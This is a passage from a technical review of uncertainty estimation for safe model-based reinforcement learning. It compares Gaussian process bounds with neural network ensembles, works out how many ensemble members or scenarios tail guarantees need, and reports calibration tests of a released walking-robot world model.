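The most serious problem is that the test data don't come from the next policy, which visits different states in different proportions. If none of 25,000 independent test transitions falls outside its interval, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.012%, but only for new transitions from the same distribution. The next policy may spend most of its time in a region that supplied only two of the 25,000 transitions.

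Safety does not strictly require coverage everywhere. The lemma behind CAP needs a large enough penalty only in the states that the chosen policy visits in the model. An ensemble that makes large errors about an overturned car may still control an upright one well. But the planner can choose a bad plan *because* the error bound along it is too small. Checking coverage only where it matters would therefore require knowing in advance which states the planner will consider.

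### What the Gaussian process takes for granted

The theorem's guarantee depends on B, the kernel and the noise, and users rarely know any of them. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a value for B makes the agent overly conservative, while too low a value may lead it to explore unsafely. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) examines SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes settings such as those of a robot's controller, trying only the ones that a Gaussian process bound certifies as safe. The paper calls the assumption of a known B "a severe limitation" and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety rests on a numerical value for B.

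Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) report in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that researchers in control commonly pick a constant for β because the theoretical value is very conservative and hard to evaluate. They then lose every guarantee that depends on the theorem. Even Chowdhury and Gopalan, in an experiment with temperature sensors, set γ to 1 because that worked best in cross-validation.

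The shortcut can compromise safety. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested such heuristics on 100 random one-variable functions, each with a norm of 10, using the correct type of kernel. These conditions were much easier than those of a real robot, yet some of the functions violated the error bounds. SafeOpt, run 10,000 times on one of them, also tried unsafe inputs.

Fiedler and colleagues offer a better remedy than a constant. They replace the information gain, which is a maximum over all possible data, with a quantity calculated from the actual data:

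β_N = B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ),

where λ̄ is the larger of 1 and λ. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also prefers bounds of this type, because they are usually less conservative and an agent can update them as data arrive. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, with 50 measurements, β was between 4.2 and 5.0 for values of δ from 10% down to 0.01%. The band contained the whole function in every one of 10,000 repetitions for each of 50 functions. At δ = 10%, the theorem would have allowed 1,000 failures per function.

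They also used the bound to control a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. With a bound computed from 100 measurements, the controller had much more freedom than under the initial limits on the force, and the constraints were still guaranteed to hold with 99.9% probability. The unknown force depended on a single variable, and Fiedler and colleagues knew B and the kernel because they had generated the force themselves.

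The guarantee can fail when the kernel is wrong. When the true functions had a length-scale of 0.2 and the regression assumed 0.5, 2 of the 50 functions left the band more often than δ allows at δ = 10%, and 13 did at δ = 0.01%. The multiplier was also smaller than with the correct kernel (3.88 instead of 4.20 at δ = 10%), so the bounds were tighter when the kernel was wrong. Fiedler and colleagues derive a second bound that accounts for a wrong kernel, and it contained every function. Its average width was about 95, although a function with a norm of 2 under a kernel of height 1 always stays between −2 and 2, so describing this as some conservatism, as they do, understates how loose the bound is.

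The opposite mistake, assuming 0.2 when the truth was 0.5, caused no failures. A short length-scale is therefore the cautious choice. However, the same function can have a larger norm under it, so B may have to rise too. People usually fit the length-scale to the data, and the theorem doesn't directly cover a kernel chosen that way.

Fiedler and colleagues also found that the failures depended on how they generated the test functions. When they built functions in the standard way, as sums of kernels, the bounds never failed more often than allowed, even with the wrong length-scale. The excess failures appeared only with a different construction, so a Gaussian process may pass a simulated test just because the test functions were easy.

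Computation is another obstacle. Exact inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. For the race car's 25,000 transitions, the matrix K has 625 million entries and takes up about 5 gigabytes. That is feasible, but computing each standard deviation then takes hundreds of millions of multiplications, and training a policy requires a great many standard deviations. For the 4 million transitions that Dyna-SAuR collected with its walking robot, K would take up 128 terabytes. The race car's input also has 45 coordinates, because it includes past measurements and commands to compensate for delays. Vignola and colleagues give the size of this input as a further reason for using an ensemble.

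Some methods with proofs need less computation. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* gives a uniform bound for an approximation that keeps a limited number of frequencies, and the bound accounts for what the approximation leaves out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, average the measurements within a fixed radius, which takes constant time per update. Their error bound is the radius times a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the unknown function can change, plus a term for noise. Suppose a map has 64 road sections, friction changes by at most 0.02 per metre, and the radius is 1 metre. After 100 nearby readings, each with a standard error of 0.06, the bound at δ = 5% is 0.020 + 0.027 = 0.047. More readings reduce only the noise term, 0.027. The method needs a finite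 set of states and known transitions, so it can learn which places are dangerous but not how a car moves.

The Lipschitz constant takes the place of B. Murali and colleagues think it can be more intuitive to estimate, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes it as about as hard to estimate as the norm. Both are partly right. An engineer can reason about how much friction changes per metre more easily than about a norm, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow patch of ice between two measured points.

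### Two conditional guarantees

Supporters of ensembles can fairly reply that both guarantees are conditional. A Gaussian process is safe if B and the kernel are right, and an ensemble is safe if β times its spread covers the error. Every method needs some assumptions. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that an agent can't extend the region it knows to be safe unless data from inside the region are informative about what lies outside, which requires some assumption of continuity.

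The condition for a Gaussian process is still the better one. It concerns the environment, specifically how quickly the true function varies and how noisy the measurements are. A user can state it before collecting any data and justify it from physics, and it then covers every episode. The condition for an ensemble concerns the trained networks and is nearly the same as the conclusion the user wants to reach. It also has to hold again each time the networks are retrained, which in the 75-episode race car experiment was after every episode.

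Both B and β are difficult to check. With noiseless data, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit the data. If that norm exceeds B, then B is too small, but a norm below B doesn't show that B is large enough. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that the norm of a fitted function underestimates the norm of the true one. The paper instead estimates an upper limit from randomly sampled functions and proves safety on that basis, so the proof depends on whether the samples resemble the true function. For an ensemble, a failed prediction can likewise show that β is too small, but no number of successful predictions can show that it is large enough.

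If the true function belongs to the kernel's RKHS, raising B to a large enough finite value makes the Gaussian process bound valid, though the agent may then hardly move. Raising β for an ensemble, however, has no effect where the members agree on a wrong answer.

A Gaussian process loses much of its advantage over an ensemble when the user fits the kernel to the data and sets β to 2, because no theorem then justifies the multiplier, just as none does for the ensemble. For a 45-coordinate race car, an ensemble may well predict better. The Gaussian process still has the advantage that, with a squared exponential kernel, its standard deviation rises to its prior value several length-scales from the data, whereas five networks can still make similar predictions there.

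## How many members a tail estimate needs

Most of the methods described so far use about five networks. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) called five the common choice in the literature, and *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still trains seven and keeps the five with the smallest prediction errors. Five members may be enough to predict the average well, but a safety constraint depends on the tail of the posterior, which contains the unlikely dynamics under which a plan fails. An ensemble of five may include none of those dynamics.

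### Five draws from the correct posterior

Assume, generously, that the ensemble's members are independent draws from the correct posterior and that the true dynamics are one more draw. For the car, this gives six friction values, five predicted and one true. Each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the road is more slippery than every member predicts with probability 1/6. In the other 83% of cases, the lowest prediction underestimates the friction, which is the safe direction. With M members, the probability of this is M/(M + 1), so reaching 95% takes 19 members and reaching 99% takes 99.

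These figures are averages over all the ensembles that training might produce, and an unlucky ensemble of 19 gives less than 95% protection. A stricter requirement is that the worst member of a given ensemble lies beyond the posterior's 95th percentile, where higher percentiles are more dangerous. Each draw falls short of that point with probability 0.95, and all five do with probability 0.95⁵ = 77%, so only 23% of five-member ensembles meet the requirement. Meeting it with 95% confidence takes 59 members.

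The spread is also uncertain. If the posterior is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and s is the standard deviation estimated from M draws (dividing by M − 1), then (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for σ:

| Members | Truth is worse than every member | Worst member is beyond the 95th percentile | 95% interval for σ |
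|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 23% | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 19 | 5% | 62% | 0.76s to 1.48s |
| 59 | 1.7% | 95% | 0.85s to 1.22s |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.4% | 0.88s to 1.16s |

In the car example, s is 0.029 across the five predictions, so the posterior standard deviation of friction could be anything from 0.017 to 0.084. With β = 2, the distance from the obstacle at which the car should start braking could then be anywhere from 30.7 to 38.3 metres.

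A larger β can allow for this uncertainty if the posterior is Gaussian. Only low friction is dangerous, so the bound is one-sided. With unlimited members, a β of 1.64 would cover the true friction 95% of the time, and the usual β = 2 would cover it 98% of the time. With five members, Student's t distribution gives a β of 2.6 for 95% coverage, and β = 2 covers the true friction 91% of the time. The correction grows quickly further into the tail, where 99.9% coverage takes a β of 8.8 with five members and 3.1 with unlimited ones. Five values are too few to check whether the posterior is Gaussian that far out, so most of the confidence in such a bound comes from assuming that it is.

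### Rare failures and worst-case averages

For a chance constraint, the planner must estimate the share p of plausible dynamics under which a plan would fail. If it approves a plan whenever all M members predict safety, a plan with failure share p passes with probability (1 − p)^M. In the earlier example, braking at 30 metres had a one-in-four chance of causing a collision under the posterior for friction. With five independent draws from that posterior, the planner would still approve the plan 24% of the time.

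If all five members of an ensemble predict safety, we can rule out only failure shares above 45% with 95% confidence. Ruling out shares above 5% takes 59 members that all predict safety, and ruling out shares above 1% takes 299.

Some constraints instead limit the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases, called the conditional value at risk. Five ensemble members are too few to estimate this. Each represents 20% of the posterior, so the estimates for the worst 1%, 5% and 20% all equal the cost under the worst member. If cost has a Gaussian distribution, its average over the worst 5% is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of five draws averages only 1.16 standard deviations above it.

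Rare collisions are even harder to estimate. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and happens in 3% of the plausible dynamics. The average cost over the worst 5% of cases is then 0.6. With five members, there is an 86% chance that none predicts the collision, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise, the estimate is 1.

### Choosing the plan after drawing the members

The calculation for chance constraints assumes that the plan is chosen before the members are drawn. A planner instead uses members already drawn to search for the highest-reward plan that they predict is safe, and it may well find one that fails under dynamics that no member represents.

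Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, worked out how many samples are enough when the search comes afterwards. The method draws N independent samples, called scenarios, from a distribution over the uncertain quantities, and finds the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Let k be the number of variables that the search can adjust. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the condition

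N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + k).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the scenarios, the chosen decision then violates the constraint in at most a fraction ε of all possible cases. This holds for a distribution of any shape.

Take a plan of eight braking commands, so k = 8, and let both ε and δ be 5%. The formula gives 40 × (3.0 + 8), or 440 scenarios. The original 2006 bound, as *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) states it, would require 1,317. Campi and colleagues also give a sharper condition, which requires

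Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N scenarios. This brings the number down to 260. For k = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which gives the same 59 as before.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) also points out, because δ enters only through a logarithm. Lowering δ from 5% to one in ten billion raises the required number from 440 to 1,242. Campi and colleagues used that level of confidence to design a controller that cancels a measured disturbance. They had to choose two gains and a bound on the output's variance, which at ε = 1% required 5,206 scenarios, and a standard solver handled these easily.

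The theorem's main assumption is that the problem is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Planning with neural networks violates this assumption. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two plans drives straight into it. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, note that scenario arguments for non-convex problems usually give a guarantee only after the solution is known. Even if the problem were convex, a policy network with 100,000 adjustable weights would require about 4 million scenarios at the same ε and δ.

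The guarantee also covers only a share of the distribution, and the one road the car drives on may belong to the 5% that the plan handles badly. Vignola and colleagues point out that the scenario approach doesn't certify a fixed system that isn't assumed to be drawn from the sampling distribution.

### One sample close to the truth

SBSRL needs a different kind of guarantee, that at least one sampled model is within ζ of the truth everywhere. Vignola and colleagues adapt a theorem by Prajapat and colleagues to show how many draws from a Gaussian process prior achieve this. The argument goes as follows:

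1. Let exp(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a function drawn from the process, with its mean subtracted, stays within ζ of zero at every input. The number φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks.
2. The target is the true function, whose distance from the prior mean has an RKHS norm of at most B. Moving the target away from zero lowers the probability of a hit by at most a factor exp(−B²/2).
3. The d_x state coordinates have independent draws, and all of them must be close. One sample therefore succeeds with probability at least p = exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).
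4. All M samples fail with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

When friction is the only unknown and its prior has mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.05, B = 1 allows a true value as low as 0.65. The lemma then requires 61 draws for a 95% chance that at least one is within 0.005 of the true value.

Getting a sample close to a whole function takes many more samples. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2, one state coordinate needs 35 samples, four need about 66,000, and the running robot's 17 would need about 9 × 10¹⁸. Even φ = 2 is optimistic, because SBSRL's proof requires a very small ζ to avoid using up the cost budget. For the squared exponential kernel, Prajapat and colleagues bound φ by a constant times (log(1/ζ))^(D+1), where D is the number of inputs to the unknown function.

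Drawing enough samples can be feasible for small problems, especially when they come from a posterior that existing data have already narrowed. For a simulated pendulum with 36 data points, Prajapat and colleagues needed only 70 samples for 99.9% confidence. Each control decision still took about 105 milliseconds to compute, longer than the simulation's 15-millisecond control interval. For a car with three unknown functions of two variables, they compared 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. More samples allowed a smaller safety margin around each predicted path, and with enough samples they could certify that the car would complete a lane change within the track.

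An agent that draws new posterior samples after every episode must also divide δ among the episodes. Under the division Vignola and colleagues suggest, the 75th episode needs about four times as many samples as it would if it used all of δ, given the same posterior.

Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples than the lemma requires were enough for safe policies in practice, with 30 for Gaussian processes and five networks in the deep version. This is plausible because a policy is safe if some sample is more pessimistic than reality along the route the policy takes, even if no sample is accurate. For the car, any friction value below the true one is enough, and a single draw from the correct posterior has an even chance of being below it. But the chance that at least one of five draws is below it is only the 83% from the first calculation, which assumes independent draws from the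 correct posterior.

### Correlated members and extra particles

Members trained on the same data with the same architecture can share errors, especially if they share layers. Suppose each member is a draw from the correct Gaussian posterior, but any two have a correlation of 0.5. This happens if half the variance comes from an error common to all members and half from errors independent between them. The ensemble's spread reflects only the independent errors, so as members are added it approaches √0.5, or about 71%, of the correct standard deviation.

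The worst member also gives less protection. With five such members, it is at least as pessimistic as the truth 73% of the time, compared with 83% for five independent members. With nineteen, the figure is 85% instead of 95%, only slightly better than with five independent ones.

Planners often simulate many more particles than they have ensemble members, which can make the sample of plausible dynamics look larger than it is. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) treat the members as the finite set of plausible dynamics and pick one at random for each prediction, as in TS1. They warn that too few members can bias the policy, but that adding members requires more computation and memory. With 2,000 particles, the car's planner would estimate very accurately how loose grit affects a stop, but its lowest friction value would still be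 0.66.

The difference is easy to calculate when each particle keeps its member for the whole rollout, as in TS∞. Suppose a plan's expected cost varies between independent members with a standard deviation of 0.4, and between particles of the same member with a standard deviation of 1. With R particles for each of M members, the estimated average cost has a standard error of

√(0.4²/M + 1²/(MR)).

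Five members with four particles each give 0.29. Keeping five members but raising the total to 2,000 particles lowers this to 0.18, and adding more cannot lower it further. Twenty members with four particles each give 0.14 with only 80 particles.

### Experiments with different ensemble sizes

Several studies have varied the number of members, but mostly to see how it affects reward. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) compared two, five and ten members, and found that two did worse and five did well enough. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on a pendulum swing-up task, with an agent that picks one member at random and plans as if it were correct. With no penalty on large actions, every size succeeded. With a moderate penalty, the ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 each succeeded in only one run out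 of five, and with a larger penalty none did. The paper calls the case for larger ensembles unconvincing, which is fair given so few runs.

*Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar, more recent result from comparing one, three, five and seven dynamics models on four simulated robot tasks. A single model did worse, but the other sizes hardly differed, so the method uses three to save computation.

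Larger ensembles help more when the members are value functions (critics) than when they are dynamics models. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the average score on four maze tasks rose from 56 with one network to 74 with four networks and 85 with 64 networks. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner uses the lowest of the networks' estimates, and performance improved up to about ten networks and then levelled off.

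In the second result, adding networks also makes the agent more pessimistic, because it takes the minimum of their estimates. For independent Gaussian estimates, the minimum lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five networks, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100. A gain from extra networks may therefore come from more caution rather than a better estimate of uncertainty.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) studied exploration, where the agent depends on the uncertainty estimate. Taking the variance directly from the members' value estimates worked better with larger ensembles. This approach was more sensitive to ensemble size than the paper's own method, which builds up the uncertainty from single steps. But more members didn't always help. The paper suggests that when rewards were rare, most members could agree on values near zero, and the agent would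 stop exploring too early.

None of these experiments measured how often the true outcome was worse than the worst member's prediction. That probability can fall from 17% to 5% without changing the average reward, because a plan that fails on one road in ten may still earn a high reward on the other nine.

SBSRL's test on the simulated cart did measure cost, and five members were already enough to keep the agent within its budget throughout training. Each ensemble size was tested in 25 runs. Even if the runs were independent, 25 without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 11% per run. All the runs used the same cart, so they can't show how often five members would be enough across different systems.

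### Getting more members for less

Training separate networks takes time in proportion to their number. SWAG can reduce this time by drawing any number of models from one training run, and members can also share layers, but both methods risk making the members more correlated. Random network distillation provides a measure of uncertainty but no alternative dynamics in which to simulate a plan, so it could supply a cost penalty but not a test of the plan under every member.

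Another option is to train many small networks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) trains 128 and keeps 100 as an approximate posterior. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 models but uses only a sample of them for its rollouts. The trained policy runs without the models, so a large ensemble needn't slow down the robot.

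These papers show that training 100 members is feasible, and 100 independent draws from the correct posterior would be enough for most of the calculations above. However, Ni and colleagues maximise average reward over the ensemble and deliberately avoid pessimism, so their good results aren't evidence that the ensemble estimates the tail well. Both methods also learn from a fixed dataset and can train their models once, whereas SBSRL updated its five-member race car ensemble after each of 75 episodes. With 100 members, that would have taken 7,500 network updates instead of 375.

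## Whether the spread matches the model's real error

An ensemble of a hundred models gives a more precise estimate of the spread between predictions than an ensemble of five, but that spread may still be much smaller than the real error. Checking this requires comparing the predictions with what the system actually did.

### Ranking errors and stating their size

A constraint may only need the spread to rank predictions, so that those with a larger spread tend to have larger errors. Or it may need the spread to have the right scale, so that a spread of 3 centimetres goes with errors of about 3 centimetres. An ensemble can rank predictions well even when its spread has the wrong scale.

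Suppose the car's model typically mispredicts the stopping distance by 10 centimetres on dry roads, 20 on damp roads and 60 on wet ones, while the ensemble's spreads are 2, 4 and 12 centimetres. The spreads rank the three road conditions correctly by error, but each spread is five times too small.

A cost penalty still works when the spread is wrong by a constant factor, because CAP's adjustment of κ compensates for it. Pan and colleagues keep a fixed share of each batch of simulated transitions, choosing those with the lowest uncertainty scores, so they only need the scores to be positively correlated with the error. The drawback is that they keep the same share even when every prediction in the batch is bad.

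A guarantee requires the spread to have the right scale, because it multiplies the spread by a β chosen in advance. If the spread is five times too small, β = 2 gives a bound of only 0.4 true standard deviations, which contains 31% of outcomes instead of 95% when errors are Gaussian. Raising β to 10 would fix this, but the guarantee would then depend on a measurement of how far off the spread is.

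Even a penalty needs the error to be roughly the same multiple of the spread everywhere, which a perfect ranking doesn't ensure. If the spread on wet roads were 6 centimetres instead of 12, the order of the three roads would not change, but the error would be ten times the spread on wet roads and five times elsewhere. A κ that suits dry roads would then allow for only half of the error on wet ones, and raising it to cover the rest would make the margin on dry roads twice as large as necessary.

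Ranking is usually measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every spread by the same positive number changes neither this correlation nor the ordinary linear one, so a high value of either doesn't show that the spreads have the right scale. Checking the scale requires a measurement such as coverage.

### Early tests of the ranking

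Lu and colleagues' 2021 comparison of penalties was mostly about ranking. They used two simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper, so any difference between prediction and outcome was the model's error.

In their first test, they trained a model on data recorded with one policy and tested it on data recorded with others. The second test imitated what happens when a policy exploits the model:

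1. Train policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty.
2. Pick the five policies whose reward the model overestimates most.
3. Record the states and actions these policies pass through in the model.
4. Load each state and action into the real simulator and compare the next states.

The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error of the prediction.

| Penalty | Other policies' data, half-cheetah | Other policies' data, hopper | Exploited model, half-cheetah | Exploited model, hopper |
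|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest learned noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties rank errors well, and the choice among them matters little. But on half-cheetah, all three did clearly worse once a policy had exploited the model, and a safe planner has to expect such exploitation. Lu and colleagues concluded that penalties still need to get better at detecting the errors that arise in this situation.

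A constraint depends most on the rare large errors. When Lu and colleagues treated the largest 1% of errors as events to detect, the total standard deviation was higher for a large error than for an ordinary one 93% of the time. Because large errors are rare, most alarms were still false. The average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over alarm thresholds, was only 25%. To avoid most of the large errors, a planner would also have to reject many harmless plans.

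This quality of ranking was enough for reward. Using the total standard deviation as the penalty, with an automatically adjusted weight and a single setting for all tasks, earned 43% more reward on average than MOPO, whose settings had been tuned for each task. The automatic weight compensated for any error in the standard deviation's scale, so this result is not evidence that the scale was right.

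### A five-member model of a walking robot

Singh measured ranking and scale separately, using the trained model released with *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. The model predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It has five members, and their spread serves as a penalty on reward. Its developers claimed only that the spread closely follows the trend of the prediction error, not that it gives a calibrated interval.

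The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes, with 50 steps per second and 45 numbers describing the robot at each step. Singh cut each episode into two stretches of 400 steps, giving 20 trajectories that don't overlap. Overlapping stretches would have counted some errors twice. The model received the first 32 steps of each trajectory and predicted up to 368 more. The most relevant horizon is 100 steps, or two seconds, because the method trains its policies on rollouts of that length.

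Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so these episodes may have been in its training set. For this reason, Singh also rebuilt the model, checked that its gradients matched the original code exactly, and trained new versions with some episodes held out. For the new tests, Singh fixed a bug in the released evaluation code that paired each state with the previous action and raised the one-step error by 55%.

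The spread helps identify which predictions are worse. Over the first 100 predicted steps, its rank correlation with the total error was 0.90. Some of that correlation is expected because errors grow during a rollout, so anything else that grows, even a step counter, will correlate with them. But the spread correlated with the error more strongly than the counter did at every horizon from 8 steps on. Over all 368 steps, its linear correlation with the error was 0.61, and 0.42 after Singh controlled for both trajectory and step number.

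The spread was much smaller than the model's real error. If it were the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, 68% of true values would lie within one spread of the prediction. Only 16% did at the first predicted step, and only 4.6% did over the first 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times as large over 100 steps and 42 times as large over 368. The one-step shortfall appeared across all 45 coordinates, so a few bad sensors don't explain it.

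No single κ or β can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31. Singh also tried a separate factor for each horizon, which partly worked.

Both coverage figures are too low. CAP's lemma adds up one-step penalties, so the 16% is the relevant figure for CAP. The 4.6% matters for anyone who treats the spread late in a rollout as the distance between the predicted robot and the real one.

### Members that share most of their weights

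One cause of the shortfall is that the five members share a large recurrent network, which summarises the robot's recent motion. Each member adds only a small output network of its own, so 89% of its parameters are shared with the other four.

The output networks can disagree only about what the shared part passes on. If the shared part drops the early signs of a slipping foot, all five make the same mistake and the spread doesn't reflect it. If shared errors alone explained the factor of 6.6 at one step, the correlation between the members' errors would have to be about 0.98. Adding more output networks would hardly help.

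Singh compared this design with ensembles of fully separate networks. On four held-out trajectories, five separate networks halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps. In a larger comparison with 20 held-out trajectories, the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so their size may explain some of the gain. When the parameter counts were matched, the ratio still fell by a factor of 1.8, but this test had only four trajectories, too few to rule out chance.

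Even the separate networks had too small a spread. At one step, their root-mean-square error was 1.6 times what the spread implied, compared with 13 times for the released model, calculated the same way. Separate networks can still share errors if they are trained on the same data.

### A loss that drives learned noise to zero

The learned noise, not the spread, should account for errors caused by random variation. In the car example, several hundred hard stops left a spread of 3 centimetres and a learned noise of 15 centimetres. Even if both are exactly right, only about 16% of real stops lie within 3 centimetres of the prediction, because loose grit and warm tyres move most of them further. Noise may also explain some of the robot's one-step shortfall, but it is unclear how much noise the recorded data contain.

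The spread in the released model can't match the real error because it is almost zero. At one step, the learned noise is 1,827 times smaller than the error. Singh traced the low noise to the loss function, though the developers took it as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness.

In the PETS loss, (y − μ)²/σ² + log σ², the first term keeps σ from getting too small. The released code instead draws a sample from the member's Gaussian and takes its squared distance from the recorded value y. The sample is μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so the expected loss is

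E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ².

This expected loss is lowest at σ = 0 for any data. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 metres and the predicted mean is correct, setting σ to 0.15 metres gives twice the expected loss of setting it to zero. Another term in the loss acts on the limits of σ, but in this code it doesn't stop the lower limit from falling.

To rule out the developers' explanation, Singh trained the same output network on artificial data whose known noise level varied 25-fold across the inputs. With the released loss, the network learned a noise level that was about 22 times too small and almost constant. The PETS loss gave a typical noise level within about 2% of the true one, but the learned noise followed only a small part of the variation.

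This collapse doesn't shrink the spread itself, which depends only on the members' means. When Singh corrected the loss in an ensemble of separate networks, calibration was no better than with separate networks alone. But because of the collapse, adding the learned noise back would not repair the intervals. The collapse would also be a serious problem for MOPO and for CAP with state vectors, which use learned noise as their whole penalty. The fault seems to be rare. Of ten public code repositories with the same kind of output network, only one used a loss like this, and only as an option. Still, anyone who relies on learned noise should check the loss in the code as well as in the paper.

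### Rollouts that start every step from the average

The released code also keeps the spread from building up. At each step it averages the five predictions and gives all five members this average as the next input. The spread at step 100 therefore includes only the members' disagreement about that step, without any disagreement from the first 99.

When the car brakes hard, the error in the ensemble's average prediction of its speed grows by 5 centimetres per second at each step, reaching about 1 metre per second after 20 steps. If every member starts each step from the average, the spread after 20 steps is still only 3 centimetres per second, about a thirtieth of the error. If each member continues from its own predictions, as in TS∞, the spread grows to about 0.6 metres per second. The error is then 1.7 times the spread, as it was at the first step.

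When Singh rolled out the robot model's members separately, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. On a logarithmic scale, this closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error. The other ensembles in the study also did better this way, but none reached 68%:

| Ensemble | Trajectories | One-step error relative to spread | Coverage over 100 steps, members rolled out separately |
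|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared layers | 20 | 13 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five members, shared layers | 4, held out | 2.8 | 46% |
| Rebuilt, five members, shared layers | 20, held out | not measured | 42% |
| Five separate networks | 4, held out | 1.6 | 60% |
| Three separate networks | 20, held out | not measured | 48% |

The 60% figure looks close to the target, but its four trajectories come from only two episodes. The 48% figure is based on more data and fewer ensemble members.

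The finding about rollouts is encouraging for safe reinforcement learning, because methods that simulate a plan under each ensemble member separately already avoid this fault. The released code also uses a single member throughout each rollout when training the policy, but Singh did not test that version.

### From single steps to a whole trajectory

Even if a better ensemble reached its stated coverage, with 95% of true values inside the intervals at every step, we could infer little about whether a 100-step trajectory would stay inside them throughout. If misses were independent, the chance would be only 0.6%, as with the 100 independent episodes earlier.

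Real errors at different steps depend on one another, which can make coverage of whole trajectories much higher or lower than if they were independent. If the only uncertainty is the road's friction, the intervals cover either every step of a trajectory or none, depending on whether the true friction lies inside its 95% interval, so they cover 95% of whole trajectories. If instead every route crosses a kerb that the model can't predict, and the intervals always miss the five steps around it out of 100, coverage per step is still 95% but no trajectory is ever fully covered.

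One can avoid assumptions about how errors depend on each other by making each interval wide enough that the chances of a miss add up to at most 5%. Over 100 steps, this requires 99.95% coverage at each step, or 3.5 standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian. Covering all 45 of the robot's coordinates as well takes 4.4 standard deviations. Twenty trajectories are far too few to check such intervals. Even if all 20 stayed inside, the share of trajectories with a miss could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

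For a constraint, however, the pessimistic cost of the whole episode only has to be at least as high as the real cost, even if some joint angles fall outside their intervals. Checking this takes one comparison per episode. Singh considered a similar test, comparing the total penalty with the model's error in total reward, but the released data lack the speed commands needed to calculate the reward.

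The evidence also comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a dataset about a thousandth the size of the one the original method trains on. Singh trained no policy, so the study can't show how much the wrong scale would reduce reward or safety. Specific factors such as 6.6 and 31 probably won't carry over to other models, but the faults in the loss and the rollouts follow from the mathematics and will appear wherever the code is written the same way.

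### Ensembles that worked on a real car

Wendl and colleagues did train policies, and they based their report of reliable uncertainty estimates on other tests besides the one of penalty weights on the cart. In one, they added random noise of up to a quarter of the largest possible action to the agent's actions. The agent stayed within its cost budget, even though its reserve policy had been trained without this noise. In another, they trained the reserve policy for the real race car on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the agent again met the constraint in all five repetitions.

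All these tests measure reward and cost, not how often the real next state fell inside the ensemble's error bounds, so they can't show whether the spread has the right scale. SOOPER would behave exactly the same if the spread were five times too small and λ were five times larger. A cautious reserve policy can also hide an error in the scale.

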